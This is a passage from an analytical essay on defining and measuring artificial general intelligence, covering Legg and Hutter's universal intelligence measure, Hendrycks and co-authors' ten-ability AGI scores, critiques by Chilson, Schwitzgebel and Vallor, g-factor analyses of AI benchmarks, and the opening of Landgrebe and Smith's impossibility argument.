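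No program can calculate K exactly, so nobody can calculate the score exactly either. Legg and Hutter compared their definition to the mathematical definition of randomness. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but defining "random" as passing a particular set of checks would be a mistake, because someone could then build a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter thought it better to define the ideal cleanly and keep improving the tests. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on such a test, though they acknowledged that deriving a practical one from the formula isn't straightforward. This approach seems a good answer to the complaint about computability. It doesn't help with the weights, because a better approximation only gets closer to a score that depends on the same weights.

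### The reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. K must therefore be defined relative to a "reference machine", a particular universal computer that runs the programs, and changing the machine can change the weight of an environment.

Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game and a maze. Agent P is good at the game and agent Q at the maze. On one reference machine the game takes 1 bit to describe and the maze takes 3, so their weights are 0.5 and 0.125. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) On another machine the lengths are reversed.

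| Agent | Reward in the game | Reward in the maze | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.125 | Score with the weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

P's score on the original machine is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2. P is nearly twice as intelligent as Q on that machine and less than half as intelligent as Q on the other, although neither agent has changed.

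Legg and Hutter pointed out that any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K. When measuring the complexity of a long string, 20 extra bits hardly matter in a million. But each extra bit halves the weight, so a 20-bit translation program can change a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the machine can change which of two agents scores as more intelligent, though they also listed objectivity among the strengths of their measure.

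Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved in 2015 that anyone free to choose the reference machine can bring any computable agent as close as they like to the top score. For example, suppose an agent presses the left button forever, whatever it observes, and an environment gives the full reward of 1 only to an agent that always presses left. The reference machine can be built to read the one-bit program "0" as a description of that environment, and to run an ordinary program only if ten 1s come before it. This machine is still universal, because it can still run any ordinary program once the 1s are added. The left-button environment has a weight of one half, and all the others have a combined weight of less than a thousandth, so the agent's score is within 0.001 of the best possible.

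A defender can reply that nobody would choose such a machine. Legg and Hutter had suggested allowing only simple machines, and they expected the choice among those to make little difference to highly capable agents. They may be right, but they offered no proof, and they reported that nobody had found an elegant way to single out the simplest machines. Judging simplicity also raises the same problem again, because how simple a machine looks depends on how one chooses to describe it.

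The case for weighting environments by simplicity is also weaker than it first appears. An agent that doesn't know what world it is in can use Occam's razor to choose between hypotheses, but it doesn't follow that a test of intelligence should give simple worlds more weight. Any particular office job might take millions of bits to describe, and its weight would then be so small that failing at it would make no visible difference to an agent's score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for weighting those environments by simplicity.

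Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, thinks this whole approach is mistaken because it is pointless to measure an AI's software alone. He argues that success also depends on the hardware that turns the software into behaviour and on the environment, which includes the people who decide whether the AI has succeeded. A change to either can turn success into failure while the software stays the same. He calls the mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought that the mind acts on the body through the pineal gland. In his view, AI researchers have replaced the gland with a Turing machine.

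This is a fair criticism of the formula's use of K, because nothing about the agent or its world determines which machine should interpret the programs. It is less fair as a criticism of how Legg and Hutter treat agents, because they allow an agent to be anything that responds to observations with actions, including a person pushing buttons. They can therefore count a robot's hardware as part of the agent.

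Bennett prefers a definition without weights, on which one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more. Such comparisons hold under any weights. In the toy example, an agent that earned 0.95 in the game and 0.85 in the maze would beat both P and Q. But the definition does not rank P against Q, because each does better than the other at some task.

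No agent beats another in this way over all computable environments. Legg and Hutter describe a game that helps to explain why. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. Saying yes wins the note, so by the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes every time. But the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. For any two agents that behave differently, someone could write an environment that punishes the cleverer one like this, and Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper includes a general result to that effect. So any ranking of agents must either weight the environments or leave some out.

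### Is AGI relative?

*The Relativity of AGI*, by Angshul Majumdar, reaches a similar conclusion about AGI itself. Majumdar treats AGI as a relation. A system can be an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution that determines how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of computing power, memory, time and other resources. He also assumes that an AGI must satisfy nine axioms. It has to:

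- succeed at a large share of the tasks;
- become competent at a new task after limited practice;
- benefit from experience with earlier tasks;
- combine tasks it can already do;
- keep working when a task changes slightly;
- pursue high-level goals;
- do better with tools than without them;
- judge its own chances of success accurately;
- respect constraints, such as safety rules.

These assumptions almost immediately imply that whether a system is an AGI depends on the distribution of tasks, since the distribution is part of the definition. The proof is disappointing. It compares a distribution containing only one task, which the agent does well, with another containing only one task, which it does badly, and neither would test generality. The proof also assumes that a suitable pass mark will satisfy all the axioms, but those about experience and tools require the agent to do better with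 experience or tools than without, and a good result on one task doesn't show that.

Some of Majumdar's bolder claims go further than his proofs. He says that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can turn an AGI into a non-AGI, but his argument needs a change larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and an agent fails on 1%. Someone would have to replace a little over 4% of the tasks with ones the agent can't do before it stopped being an AGI. Only an agent already at the limit is as fragile as he suggests. His theorem against universal robustness has a similar gap, because it counts any damage as a violation, which is correct only if the tolerance is zero.

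Majumdar also argues that no program can decide from an agent's code whether the agent is an AGI, and that an AI therefore can't certify its own general intelligence. He relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly answer such a question about the behaviour of every possible program. But the theorem depends on programs that may run forever, whereas his agents have to stay within a fixed budget. If there are finitely many tasks and each one ends, an examiner could in principle test an agent on all of them. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every agent, so someone might still be able to check a particular one.

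These problems don't refute the relativity itself, but it is less damaging than Majumdar thinks. A watch is waterproof only relative to a depth, so manufacturers print "50 m" on the back. Majumdar calls AGI timelines category errors when they don't specify the tasks, but a forecaster can meet this objection by specifying them.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and his co-authors base their tasks on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed the theory over a century by analysing which test results tend to go together. It arranges abilities in three layers, with many narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and the g factor at the top. Most major intelligence tests given to individuals now follow it. Kevin McGrew, who helped to develop the theory, is one of the paper's co-authors.

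They test ten broad abilities and give each a weight of 10%, in order to reward breadth. A system that passes everything scores 100%, which they count as AGI. Here are their results for two OpenAI models, with each ability marked out of 10:

| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, clear prose, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
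| Mathematics | arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, induction, planning, reading other minds | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and updating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
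| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | reading, writing, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The zeros for memory storage come from tests such as recalling the gist of a story or film, following a user's preferences over time without reminders, and repeating a short text exactly after a delay. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so a later model that proved new theorems could not score higher there.

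The published results stop at GPT-5. New models can't be scored automatically, because the framework is a description of tasks rather than a dataset, and people must assess each task by hand with the best tests available. The 57% figure is therefore more than a year old and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### What the total hides

The paper gives a reason for covering many abilities, but hardly any for counting them equally. Speed counts as much as reasoning, and within general knowledge, culture counts as much as common sense. Other weights are easy to defend. A university might care most about knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, and give each of them 20%, leaving the other six to share the rest. An employer who wants an assistant to stay for years might give 20% to each of the three kinds of memory and divide the remaining 40% among the other seven.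 Applied to the published marks, these weights give:

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten equal | 27% | 57% |
| The university's | 39% | 79% |
| The employer's | 24% | 44% |

How close GPT-5 was to AGI depends on the weights. Its score of 57% suggests a little more than halfway, but it was most of the way there on the university's weights and less than halfway on the employer's. None of these scores measures how hard the remaining part will be. The missing points for memory storage, for example, might need one engineering trick or ten years of research.

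However, two of the paper's claims don't depend on the weights. The first is that GPT-5 outscores GPT-4. It did at least as well on all ten abilities, so it scores at least as high under any weighting. Such a comparison is possible here because the list is short, whereas one system almost never matches or beats another across all of Legg and Hutter's environments. The second is the definition of AGI. A system reaches 100% only by getting full marks on every ability that counts, and it then scores 100% under any weights. The weighting objection therefore applies only to scores between 0% and 100%.

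The threshold does depend on which abilities are on the list. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and his co-authors left out six physical or sensory domains that appear in McGrew's version of the human theory, which includes smell, touch and movement. They did this to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight in its generality score, on the grounds that the body is central to human thought. The other half is an average of four cognitive abilities, so a system with no body could never score more than 50%, however well it reasoned. The two groups therefore reached incompatible conclusions about whether an AGI needs a body, a question that the theory of human abilities was never meant to settle.

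The total also depends on how many abilities are on the list. McGrew's earlier table treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one ability. If storage and retrieval shared a single score, there would be nine abilities and GPT-5's total would rise to 61%, with no change in what it can do.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* keeps the ten abilities but recalculates the total using a range of averages, some of which penalize weaknesses more than others. A geometric average multiplies the ten marks and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole total zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero this way, which hides the large improvement that an ordinary average shows. The argument for penalizing weaknesses is that human abilities depend on one another, and a person who can't form new memories usually can't live alone. This is probably too harsh on a machine that can look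 up its own notes.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes the theory of human abilities from the AGI scores based on it. Psychologists developed the theory long before anyone wanted a verdict on AI, which is some protection against bias. But whoever builds a score still chooses how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and what counts as passing. The paper recommends that they disclose these choices. It also points out that *A Definition of AGI* doesn't state whether a system passes if it performs a task only when someone prompts it. This matters a great deal to anyone who expects an AGI to act on its own.

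### Tests made for people

Suppose everyone agreed on the weights. The individual tests might still measure something different in a machine from what they measure in a person.

Mitchell's point about the bar exam applies here too, since a good score supports wider conclusions about a person than about a machine. Legg and Hutter had already given a reason for this, which is that a computer, unlike a human, could be just a collection of separate programs for answering intelligence-test questions. They cited a program that got a respectable IQ score and said such a machine might be nearly useless at anything else.

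*A Definition of AGI* partly avoids this problem by testing ten abilities separately, down to narrow skills such as following a musical beat, because a system might pass a broader test by using a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. This makes a high score harder to get with a trick, since a single program for number sequences would earn a few points at most. But each test still has to indicate a broader ability. Story recall, for example, is tested because people who can recall stories can usually also remember what their manager said last week.

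How well this works probably varies from one ability to another. A calculus problem tests roughly the same thing in a machine as in a student, provided the answer wasn't in the machine's training data. Reaction time is at the other extreme. Psychologists measure it because they think it reflects how efficiently a person's brain processes information, but a language model's reaction time depends largely on the chips it runs on and how many people are using them. Memory storage is in the middle. A model that keeps notes and reads them the next day might do a long job well but fail a test that forbids notes. It might also pass a test that allows notes but, after a month, have too many to use well.

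Psychologists faced the same question about people and answered it by checking whether scores predicted anything else, such as success at school. Researchers could do the same with machines by testing a few dozen models on memory storage, giving each a project lasting several weeks, and seeing whether the models with better memory scores also managed the projects better. Until someone does this, the ten marks are best read as a record of which human tests a system can pass.

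### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, give the most careful version of the weighting objection. They accept that general intelligence exists, and their definition is close to Legg and Hutter's sentence, but adds that a system has to reach its goals by using information. They reject the sum because, in their view, general intelligence is a matter of degree along a huge number of dimensions, and nobody can reduce these to a single scale without making arbitrary choices.

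They ask the reader to imagine someone trying. This person would have to divide all cognitive work into types of task, decide how much each type matters, measure a system on every type and combine the results. The resulting "Model X" might give the system an intelligence of 3.56. But there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. The university's and employer's weights above are a small example of this.

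The obvious solution is to use humans as the standard, as *A Definition of AGI* does, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel regard this as arbitrary too. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and humans are bad at many things that other creatures or machines do easily, such as talking to dolphins by echolocation or calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A test built around what humans do well will make humans look general. But this is a weak objection for someone who wants to know when a machine could do a human's job, because that person has a good reason to care about human tasks in particular.

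Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside weaknesses that hardly any human has. They draw two lessons. First, a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. An image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people aren't intelligent. Second, a high IQ score doesn't show that a machine has general intelligence, because the link between IQ tests and wider ability is known to hold, at best, only in humans. Both lessons seem right, and they would rule out much of what people say publicly for and against AI. But strange mistakes do count against a system's generality if they are common enough and affect important tasks, since generality consists of being able to do such tasks.

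Chilson and Schwitzgebel's proposal to abandon the whole sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence is harder to accept. They say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If these systems rank as narrower under Model X, Model Y and nearly all the other models, the comparison isn't arbitrary, even though no single scale is correct. In the same way, a machine could one day rank as more general than any human under nearly all plausible models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this unlikely, because they expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human brains and AI systems work differently. But that prediction about machines doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale.

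One can also reply that many useful measures are partly arbitrary. Doctors give newborns an Apgar score by rating five signs, including heart rate and skin colour, from 0 to 2 and adding up the ratings. Nobody believes the five signs matter exactly equally, but the score is still useful because it is quick and a very low total indicates that a baby needs help. Economists who calculate a price index also have to decide how much weight to give bread relative to rent, and they base this on what households spend.

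These examples suggest that an arbitrary index is acceptable if it has a purpose that constrains the weights or lets people check the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could agree, since they say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. An index of how much paid work a machine can do could use wages as weights. *A Definition of AGI* is in a weaker position, because it says that it doesn't measure economic value and that its score doesn't directly predict automation. It is unclear what the total is supposed to predict instead. The ten separate marks are more useful, since they show a developer what to work on and an employer what to watch out for.

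How much the weights matter also depends on the systems being scored. People's scores on different mental tests are correlated, so most sensible weightings put a group of people in roughly the same order. GPT-5's scores ranged from 0 to 10, and with a profile that uneven, the total depends almost entirely on the weights. Later models could become more even, which would shrink the disagreement between Model X and Model Y. Or they could keep improving at what they already do well, which would make the totals depend even more on who chose the weights.

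## The comparison of general intelligence with phlogiston

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that general intelligence exists and object only to putting it on a single scale. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks it doesn't exist. She compares it to phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed was in everything that burns, but which turned out not to exist. If she is right, asking when a machine will have general intelligence is a mistake, because the question assumes that there is such a thing.

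### Vallor's argument

Vallor made the comparison in London on 2 October 2025, at an event announced in the Royal Society's *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Turing Test* (2025). She summarised it that evening in a social media post, which the blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* quotes. She wrote that general intelligence is "an outmoded scientific concept that does not refer to anything real", and that a richer scientific framework can better explain anything it once explained.

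In 2026 Vallor repeated the argument in a Santa Fe Institute seminar hosted by Melanie Mitchell, and called on scientists to help "delegitimise" the concept in both research and policy, as they once did with phlogiston and the aether. She thinks policymakers have come to treat AGI as inevitable and preparing for it as urgent, so they keep asking when it will arrive. She wants them to ask instead which intelligent abilities, human or not, people and the planet need to survive and flourish but don't yet have.

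The demand doesn't follow from the claim that general intelligence isn't real. Astronomers know the sun doesn't rise, but they don't object to the word "sunrise". Vallor also needs the premise that the concept does harm, which she has argued for separately. *75 Years of the Turing Test*, an attendee's account of the London meeting, quotes her as saying that AGI is "always in the future, which allows you to ignore its current harms". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she makes a related complaint that the word "superhuman" erases what matters most about being human.

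The science writer Philip Ball reports that she also dismissed AGI as meaningless. If that was her view, the phlogiston comparison is a bad way to express it, because the word "phlogiston" had a meaning. Chemists could discover that phlogiston did not exist only because they knew roughly what it was supposed to do.

Alison Gopnik argues that there is no general intelligence because mental abilities trade off against each other. She told Scientific American that similar limits apply to machines, and called AGI "a very good marketing slogan". Vallor's argument is about whether science has any use for the concept, and does not depend on these trade-offs.

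### Phlogiston and the aether

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl developed the phlogiston theory in the early eighteenth century. On this theory, wood, charcoal and metals all contain phlogiston and release it when they burn or rust. A log shrinks to a little ash because its phlogiston escapes, and a candle under a glass jar goes out because the air in the jar can't absorb any more. Metal heated in air crumbles to a powder, which chemists called a calx, and they could recover the metal by heating the calx with charcoal, which was supposedly rich in phlogiston. The theory correctly treated burning, rusting and smelting as one kind of process, running forwards or backwards.

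Metals gain weight when they turn into calx, although the theory held that they lose phlogiston. Some defenders replied that phlogiston had negative weight. In 1774, Joseph Priestley heated the calx of mercury without any charcoal and still got the metal back, along with a gas in which candles burned brilliantly. Priestley called the gas "dephlogisticated air" and thought candles burned so well in it because it could absorb a lot of phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier called it oxygen and argued that burning things take it in, which explained the extra weight. By 1800 most chemists agreed with Lavoisier, though Priestley never did.

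Physicists once thought that light waves must travel through a medium, the aether, as sound travels through air. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the aether by comparing the speed of light in two perpendicular directions, and found no sign of it. Einstein's theory of relativity then made the aether unnecessary. For both phlogiston and the aether, a rival theory explained the same facts and more, so Vallor's comparison commits her to producing a rival theory, and the "richer scientific frame" of her post is presumably meant to be one.

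Hasok Chang, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, argues in *Is Water H2O?* (2012) that chemists dropped phlogiston too early. Metals resemble one another more than their calxes do, and the theory attributed this to the phlogiston that all metals contain. Lavoisier had no explanation for the resemblance. The modern explanation is that all metals have loosely held electrons, which they give up when they rust, so phlogiston was in some ways a crude idea of the electron. Lavoisier's theory also included a weightless fluid of heat that doesn't exist. Chang thinks that if some chemists had kept working with phlogiston, they might have connected chemistry with electricity sooner.

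Nobody can know what those chemists would have found, and phlogiston resembles the electron mainly in hindsight. But Chang's argument is a good reason to hesitate over "delegitimise", at least in research, because a mistaken concept can still draw attention to facts that its successor neglects. The argument is much less relevant to policy, because chemists who kept a bad theory for another twenty years would have wasted mostly their own time, whereas Vallor is worried about governments.

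### Measuring temperature first

Chang's earlier book, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), describes the history of a more successful concept, temperature. People had thermometers for more than two centuries before they knew what temperature was, and it wasn't obvious how to check them. Testing whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter requires a thermometer one already trusts. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed by several degrees in between.

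In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without relying on a theory of heat, by checking whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another when he varied how they were made. Mercury thermometers made with different types of glass disagreed, so they couldn't all be right. Air thermometers agreed much better, so he adopted them. Physicists later gave temperature a theoretical definition and connected it with the motion of molecules.

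The concept of temperature changed over time. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black had to distinguish it from heat, because melting ice absorbs heat without getting any warmer. A defender of general intelligence can therefore admit that the concept is crude and may turn out to be two concepts, and still hope that it is more like temperature than phlogiston.

### The g factor

If general intelligence refers to anything in humans, the best candidate is the g factor, which is inferred from correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported these correlations in 1904, and later research has confirmed them many times, even between tests that look unrelated.

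Suppose a large group of people take four tests, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.4, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A statistician rescales the scores so that each test has the same spread, then looks for the weighted sum of the four that varies most from person to person. This sum is called the first principal component, and it is a common way to extract g. Here all four tests get the same weight, and the component's share of the total variance is

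(1 + 3 × 0.4) / 4 = 55%

A general factor extracted from four unrelated tests would explain 25% of the variance in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual figure for humans at 40–60%.

Spearman thought that a kind of "mental energy" lay behind the correlations. Two rival models show how they could arise without it.

Godfrey Thomson proposed the first in 1916. Suppose that the mind consists of 1,000 small, independent processes, each of which works better in some people than in others, and that each test draws on 400 of them at random. Any two tests will then share about 160 processes, and their correlation will be 160/400, or 0.4. The first component again accounts for 55% of the variance, although the model contains no general ability.

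Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed the second, the mutualism model, in 2006. In this model, abilities are unrelated in early childhood but help each other grow. A larger vocabulary helps a child follow arithmetic lessons, for example, and being good at arithmetic makes science books easier. In a simple version with four abilities, if each one ends up 0.136 points higher for every point of each of the other three, the correlations among adults are 0.4 and the component accounts for 55% of the variance.

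These models produce the same table of correlations as a single capacity would, so no analysis of that table can tell them apart, but experiments might. If mutualism is right, teaching children one ability should slowly raise the others, whereas on Thomson's model it should raise scores only on tests that involve the processes the teaching improved.

Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes it. The evidence for the pattern is strong. The g factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlate at above 0.95, and g predicts job performance, education and health. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist who spoke to Scientific American, is more sceptical about what the tests measure. Schoolchildren now learn calculus and programming, which almost nobody could do a few hundred years ago, and he attributes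 this to accumulated knowledge and changed priorities rather than greater intelligence. That is a good reason not to compare scores across centuries, but it doesn't explain away the correlations among people who grew up at the same time.

Vallor's comparison with phlogiston seems to fit Spearman's mental energy, which nobody has found, but not psychometric g, which describes a real pattern in test scores.

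However, g summarises differences between people, whereas AGI is about how much one machine can do. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and g would disappear, however much each person could do. Accepting g therefore doesn't show that AGI is possible.

### Do AI models have one too?

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes the naive assumption behind many leaderboards, which is that each benchmark measures a separate ability unrelated to the others. That assumption is clearly false. Several groups have repeated Spearman's analysis with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests, and most found one dominant factor:

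- Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts, their general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75%, for 156 models on 10 benchmarks.
- *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) gives almost 70%, although up to three factors were larger than chance would produce.
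- Krakauer gets 90%, but only 19 models had scores on all five of his benchmarks.
- Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives about half, for a larger and more varied set of benchmarks.

An earlier study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues instead found separate factors for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning, though these were also correlated. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because any five similar benchmarks will produce a high one.

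Release dates also inflate the correlations between benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that different benchmarks give. The median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, such as maths and coding. But some of these benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, his figure fell from 90% to 77%. The general factor is therefore smaller than it first appears, but still larger than the one in humans.

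Krakauer also thinks the general factor has been shrinking. Among seven models from 2023 and early 2024, when every company was mostly building bigger versions of the same design, it accounted for 92% of the variance. Among seven from the middle of 2024, when companies had begun to specialise, it accounted for 77%. A decline is plausible, but each group had only seven models, and his statistical checks never confirmed a second factor.

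Krakauer also finds that 7 of the 10 correlations left after subtracting the general factor are negative, and he concludes that, beneath the general factor, getting better at one thing means getting worse at another. The negative correlations are mostly an effect of the subtraction. His five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. Five leftover scores that vary equally and sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24.

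Competition maths still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding. These pairs are more informative because they suggest some real structure besides the general factor.

### One factor without one capacity

Expensive hotels tend to have better beds, better breakfasts and faster internet than cheap ones because their owners spent more on everything. An analysis of hotel ratings would show a strong general factor, even though no hotel contains a single part that produces both the beds and the breakfasts.

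Epoch AI describes the same ambiguity in AI, using two hypothetical worlds in which benchmark scores look roughly the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want them all.

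The limited evidence slightly favours the contingent world. Epoch AI found a second, much weaker dimension in the scores. Models that score high on it are good at tasks where they act on their own, but bad at vision and advanced maths. A colleague recognised this pattern as Claude, the model family made by Anthropic, which has concentrated on coding. Apparently that effort didn't make the models exceptional at maths as well. Epoch AI doesn't consider this strong evidence, and gives more weight to how much developers spend on specialised training data. But even that spending is compatible with the deep world, if training on one specialism helps with many others.

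The general factor is a statistical property of a population of models, so it can't establish what is inside any one of them. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which uses the same statistics, calls the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive. Researchers would get much better evidence by training a single model further on mathematics alone and seeing whether it also got better at, say, contract law. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on a benchmark that tests something unusual follow the general dimension, but admits that outsiders don't know what counts as unusual because they don't know what the models saw in training.

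### Which precedent fits

Regnault's test makes it possible to compare the two precedents, temperature and phlogiston, without a theory of intelligence. Independently designed batteries of human intelligence tests agree closely on g, as Regnault's air thermometers agreed with one another. Chemists never had a comparable way to measure how much phlogiston a metal contained. Temperature therefore seems the better precedent for human intelligence, at least for measurement. The g factor has lacked an agreed theory for over 120 years, but thermometers were in use for longer than that before there was an agreed theory of temperature.

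Measurement of AI capability is still at the stage of mercury and alcohol thermometers. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one score, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that puts model capabilities and benchmark difficulty on a single numerical scale. Because the method assumes that capability has one dimension, the existence of the index is no evidence that it does, although the good fit between the index and the actual scores is some evidence. Epoch AI says the scale is arbitrary, and that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* develops the point about scales. A rise of ten points in one part of the index need not be the same improvement as ten points in another, just as an even rise in a column of alcohol need not be an even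 rise in temperature.

One could apply Regnault's test by splitting the benchmarks into two sets with nothing in common, building an index from each, and checking whether the two indexes rank newly released models in the same order. If they usually do, the general score measures something stable, even if what it measures is still unknown.

A harder test, and one fairer to Vallor, would compare the predictions of her richer framework with those of a single score. Researchers could describe each model by a profile of a dozen separate abilities and use the profiles to predict results on unfamiliar tasks. If the profiles predicted far better than the single score, scientists would have the same reason to drop general intelligence that chemists had for dropping phlogiston. If they predicted only slightly better, the single score would be worth keeping as a rough summary. The concept might also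 split, as an earlier concept split into heat and temperature, perhaps into how much a system can already do and how fast it learns.

### An economic term

*AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* agrees with Vallor about much of the science, including that memory, speed and the quality of training data are different things and that no rule of thumb is good for every problem. But it argues that AGI makes sense as a product even if it doesn't as a scientific goal, and compares it to a word processor. There is no general capacity for processing words, because typing, moving a paragraph and checking spelling have little in common. Yet everyone knows what a word processor is. In the 1960s, offices employed large numbers of people, mostly women, to do this work, and the word processor changed those offices completely without taking over every task in them. Similarly, an AGI would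 be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks well enough for people to use it instead of hiring someone.

This seems a good answer to the charge that AGI refers to nothing, and it also works in the contingent world. But it has a drawback, which the author partly acknowledges by warning against extending the idea of general intelligence to any future machine. A buyer who knows that a program is a word processor can't infer from this whether it could learn to do the accounts. People who expect an AGI to master fields that nobody trained it for, because it is generally intelligent, are relying on the scientific concept again, and Vallor's objection applies to them.

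It applies less well to the policymakers she wants to redirect. Her question about which abilities people and the planet lack is a good one for anyone deciding what research to fund. But a finance ministry that depends on income tax also has to estimate when machines will be able to do most office work, and it can do that without believing in general intelligence.

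## Two arguments that AGI is impossible

Vallor thinks it is a mistake to ask when AGI will arrive. Other critics accept the question and answer "never". Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argued in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is mathematically impossible. In 2024, a group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij published what it called a formal proof that nobody can feasibly create a human-like mind by machine learning.

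Both arguments assume, at least for the sake of discussion, that a computer could run the right program if somebody had it, but conclude that nobody can find it. Dreyfus had also thought that simulating a brain was possible in principle and hopeless in practice, but he didn't claim to have a mathematical reason.

### Intelligence as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate their book's argument and answer its critics. In outline, it goes like this:

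1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic. Roughly, this means that an average over time differs from an average across cases, so a sample of past behaviour can be a poor guide to what comes next.
3. Nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of such a system, either by writing down equations or by training a neural network.
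4. Computers can only run mathematical models.
5. So no computer will ever reproduce the behaviour that intelligence produces, and AGI is impossible.

Faster hardware would make no difference, because the argument is about which models people can obtain.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", which can be very complicated but whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A complex system evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings and reacts differently in different contexts, and even the range of states it can be in changes.

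Rapaport (2023), a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, gives the most thorough reply to the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* He points out that the book almost defines a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough to make reliable predictions. That makes step 3 true more or less by definition, so the argument depends on whether intelligence needs such a system. He also notes that a textbook on complex systems cited in the book takes the opposite view and calls them algorithmic.

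### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

A system is ergodic if watching one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases at once. Suppose that x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on are the states a system passes through, and f is some quantity one can measure in each state. In an ergodic system, for almost every starting point,

[f(x₀) + f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ₋₁)] / n → E[f]

as n grows, where E[f] is the average over all the states the system could be in, weighted by their probability.

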